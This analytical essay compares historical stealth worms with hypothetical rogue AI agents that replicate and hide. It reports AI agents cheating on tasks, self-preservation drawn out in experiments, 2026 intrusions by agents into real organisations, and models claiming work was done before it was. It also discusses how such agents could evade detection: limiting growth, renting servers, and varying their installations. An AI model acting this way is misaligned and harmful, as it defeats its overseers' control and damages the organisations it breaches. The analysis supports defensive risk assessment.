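80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a METR study of whether AI models could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. It says a model might take extra computing power simply because training rewards models for pursuing the task in front of them very aggressively. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. An agent like that has reason to take extra machines now, to finish its current task, and little reason to wait until next year. Flagrant cheating is also poor practice for spreading unnoticed, as a quiet worm does.

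That may change. The Palisade researchers point out that companies are training models to pursue longer-term goals, and that an agent with a long-term goal does better if it survives and controls more resources. They cite older theoretical work predicting that such goals lead to self-preservation. The prediction is plausible, but the experiments they describe mostly triggered self-preservation by putting models in special situations.

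A government or criminal group could also deploy an agent and tell it to spread slowly, much as Stuxnet's makers wrote restraint into its code. The agent would not need a motive of its own. I find this version of the threat easier to believe, but most of the patience would come from the humans.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations several times. One of OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and others attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during security tests.

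| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44 to 74 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest, counted to disclosure |

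Anthropic's delay was the longest, and chance played a large part in ending it. Securonix's *Episode II*, a security vendor's commentary, relays reports that Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test sessions after the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face. Two of the victims reportedly learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. One discovery led to another, as it did when analysts found other worms because of Stuxnet, so the three delays are not independent.

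None of these agents has been shown to be trying to replicate slowly and secretly. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* describes OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack as fixated on the benchmark they were trying to solve. They had no obvious reason to stay on the victim's machines once they had what they needed. An agent that leaves after a weekend may go unnoticed because it is gone, without having to stay hidden for as long as a worm does.

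The agents also ran at least nominally under their developers' control and left records that the developers could search. Anthropic's delay therefore measures how long nobody looked at those records. An agent running its own weights on stolen machines would leave no such central record and might last longer. But it would also have to go unnoticed on every machine it used, which these agents never had to do.

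The incidents show that some organisations can overlook an AI intruder for months, even when it makes no special effort to persist. This is useful evidence about the victims' defences, but we can learn little from it about how the risk of detection would add up across many hosts, which determines whether a slow outbreak can survive.

### Growth and long concealment pull apart

The quietest worms, fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5, had limited jobs and did not have to keep growing, whereas the rogue agent in the argument is supposed to grow while staying hidden for years.

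In the exposure model, making each host ten times less conspicuous extends the life of a program that stays on fifty hosts from 3.8 years to 38 years, but a program that doubles every 60 days gains only about 200 days. Better judgement would therefore help an agent most if the agent stopped growing.

A worm or rogue agent can still do damage from a small number of hosts. Duqu's operators needed only about fifty machines for their spying, and a rogue agent on fifty well-chosen servers could be dangerous. But that is a different threat from a population that keeps expanding, and a risk assessment should not assume that an agent could spread widely and stay as hidden as it would on a few machines.

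An agent could also expand by renting servers instead of breaking into them. METR's threat model is about acquiring resources, and AISI's tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider. The history of worms is a poor guide here, because a rented server has no victim who might find a strange file on it, though it does have a provider who expects payment. AISI's tests also include the identity checks an agent would have to pass to use financial services, but AISI stresses that its versions of these tasks are simpler than the real ones.

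### Fixed code had careful planners

Stuxnet's code was fixed, so the worm relied on the judgement of its makers, who knew the plant's layout and which contractors could carry it there. A self-directed agent would have to collect such information itself. It could read documents on an infected machine and change its plans accordingly, which no worm of that period could do. But every search would be another action a defender might notice, and nobody would have rehearsed the attack beforehand.

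Spying programs that people steered by hand are a closer comparison to a cautious AI agent. Flame went unrecognised for about four years and Duqu for less than one. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years without using a worm. The operators' good judgement may have helped in all three cases, but it did not guarantee a long stay. Volt Typhoon is the best precedent for the worry about such an agent, because it shows what skilled intruders can do if they settle into a few networks and do not need to copy themselves.

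It is hard to say how close AI agents are to such skill, because assessments go out of date quickly. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which the security laboratory Irregular wrote before the incidents of July 2026, found that models struggled in noisy, open-ended environments and relied on people to set objectives, coordinate the work and correct errors. At the end of June, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on its own. Irregular also evaluated the model and found that it still struggled with well-defended targets.

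The attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents got into the company's production systems, collected login details and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Although one model had fallen short in a test, OpenAI's agents had now carried out a long intrusion against a real company. They had not shown they could do it quietly, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start.

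### An agent has to keep running

A copy of Stuxnet 0.5 could lie dormant in a project archive until an engineer opened the project. An agent's weights can also lie idle on a disk, but if the agent's advantage over a worm is its judgement, it can use that advantage only while the model is running.

Running copies of an AI model takes far more hardware than a worm needs. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the Palisade researchers ran the model on two high-end GPUs that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. Fifty copies of that smaller model running continuously for 3.8 years would use computing time worth roughly $1.7 million to $3.3 million. Owners who wanted to use those machines or rent them out would have good reason to investigate the missing capacity.

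An agent that ran less would use less of its hosts' computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* suggests that it would also be less capable. AISI tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a corporate network and one with 7 steps on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computation a model could use during the attack, so each doubling added about the same amount. An agent that halved its computation would therefore lose only about as much performance as one doubling adds. The need for computation is a real handicap for a hidden agent, but it does not prove that one could not last.

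The Palisade researchers list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and new model-serving processes as possible signs of a replicating agent, but caution that all of these are routine at organisations that work with AI. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers currently have suitable GPUs, but the smaller Qwen models already fit within the limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for models that run on consumer graphics cards. If capable models keep shrinking, an agent will have many more possible hosts.

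Hardware would be much less of an obstacle inside an AI company, which already has the weights and many GPUs. The rogue deployments that METR studied deserve separate treatment from worms because they may not need to make the difficult move to a suitable host. But the company also owns every machine involved, so it can search them all without first having to find the victims.

The most capable closed models have another weakness. Unless a model steals its own weights, it depends on its developer's servers even when directing an attack elsewhere, so the developer can stop every session from one place. The Palisade researchers' warning that replicating agents have no single off switch applies only once an agent has a copy that runs independently.

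### Identical weights, different behaviour

The exposure model assumes that discovering one copy exposes all of them. That may not hold for AI agents, since two copies of the same model can behave quite differently.

The models themselves would usually be identical. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy, leaving no variation for natural selection to work on. An outbreak of such copies would not gradually evolve a stealthier agent. The paper therefore explores having a model write the code and training material for its offspring instead. Its basic tests used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Qwen3.6-27B has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

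Searching for identical weights only partly helps to find the other copies. A file that matches a stolen, unreleased model would be strong evidence of an intrusion, but one that matches a public Qwen model could be someone's ordinary download. In the Palisade test, the agents also gave their copies different folders and start-up scripts, so a search for one particular installation could miss the rest.

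Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* compares four real intrusions involving AI agents and finds that no individual tool mattered very much in any of them, although investigators usually assume that an intruder's tools matter a great deal. If an agent writes whatever it needs on the spot, defenders may learn little from its old tools about what it will use next.

This weakens the assumption of a single discovery, but being recognized would still hurt the agent. Defenders would know that a campaign existed and which model it used, and could run a captured copy in a laboratory to study its behavior. Other victims would have a reason to check their machines.

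### What cheaper analysis does to time to recognition

AI also helps malware analysts. SentinelLabs, the research group that explained fast16, used that investigation to test other AI models in July 2026. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the group's account, describes the results.

At first, AI models could help with the analysis but not do it alone. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to work out what fast16 was for. At best they concluded, as most human analysts first had, that it was a rootkit, a program that hides other malware. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much more useful as assistants, helping a less experienced analyst do in 8 to 10 hours what had taken the expert Vitaly Kamluk three weeks.

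SentinelLabs then built a test with eight stages. A model received the fast16 file, a standard tool for reading compiled programs, and a workspace without internet access. It had to label the program's parts in detail and cite a specific place in the code for every claim. Later stages added evidence, including versions of the engineering software that fast16 targeted and two programs it did not target. The model also had to check published claims about fast16 against its own findings and write a complete report.

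GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, although some of its runs lasted a day or two. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to declare work finished before fixing visible faults. A single run of GLM-5.2, on a budget of $100, lost 113 of the functions it was analysing and had to restore them from a backup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs.

One of Sol's serious mistakes was to propose that fast16 was a harmless compatibility tool, because some of its rules also matched the two programs that were not targets. Sol then checked whether the matches added up to a meaningful set of changes. They did in the real target but produced only fragments in the other two programs, so Sol withdrew the idea and corrected the work that depended on it.

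SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families had finished the test by September. It also mentions an automated check that reported "no failures" on a wrong conclusion. SentinelLabs ran each model only a few times, and its staff stepped in at important moments. In the second stage, they also gave the models a copy of the engineering software that fast16 targeted, though identifying that software had been a large part of the problem in the original investigation.

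AI agents did less well on a broader test, DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs and adding protections against analysis, so that no model could have seen the code in training. The best of five AI agents fully solved 31.5 percent of the programs. AI analysis is clearly useful, but agents can't be relied on to explain every file they are given.

Cheaper analysis could still shorten the time to recognition a great deal, because the worms that stayed unexplained for longest spent much of that time in defenders' hands:

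| Program | From earliest known date to first captured sample | From sample to public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fast16 | About 11 years | About 9.5 years |
| Fanny | At most 5 months | About 6 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | None, since the sample is the earliest known date | 63 months |

If analysts had understood each sample on the day it arrived, fast16 would have stayed unnoticed for about 11 years instead of more than 20, and Fanny for less than half a year. Much of the delay came from a shortage of people with the time and a reason to look. This is another problem for the claim that the worms' restraint kept them hidden so long.

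Somebody still has to choose which files to examine. The GLM-5.2 run had a budget of $100, and at that price a first attempt at a million unexplained files would cost $100 million. Cheaper sorting would help, and Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* gives an example. In a single run, the company's malware-analysis agent, Project Ire, examined a file without being told what it was and described how it worked as a backdoor. Most major security products still did not flag that file on 4 June. This is a company's account of one success with its own product, so it does not show how often the agent misses malware or flags harmless programs as malicious.

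Faster analysis cannot help with a worm that nobody has captured. Today's models would not have shortened fast16's first 11 years, unless easier analysis had also encouraged people to collect and submit more odd files. Tools that explain a worm's code may also reveal less about an AI agent, because its intentions are not listed as rules in its weights. Analysts would have to look at its instructions and records instead. In the Palisade demonstration, each agent passed the original prompt to the next machine, so anyone who captured a copy could have read its instructions in plain English.
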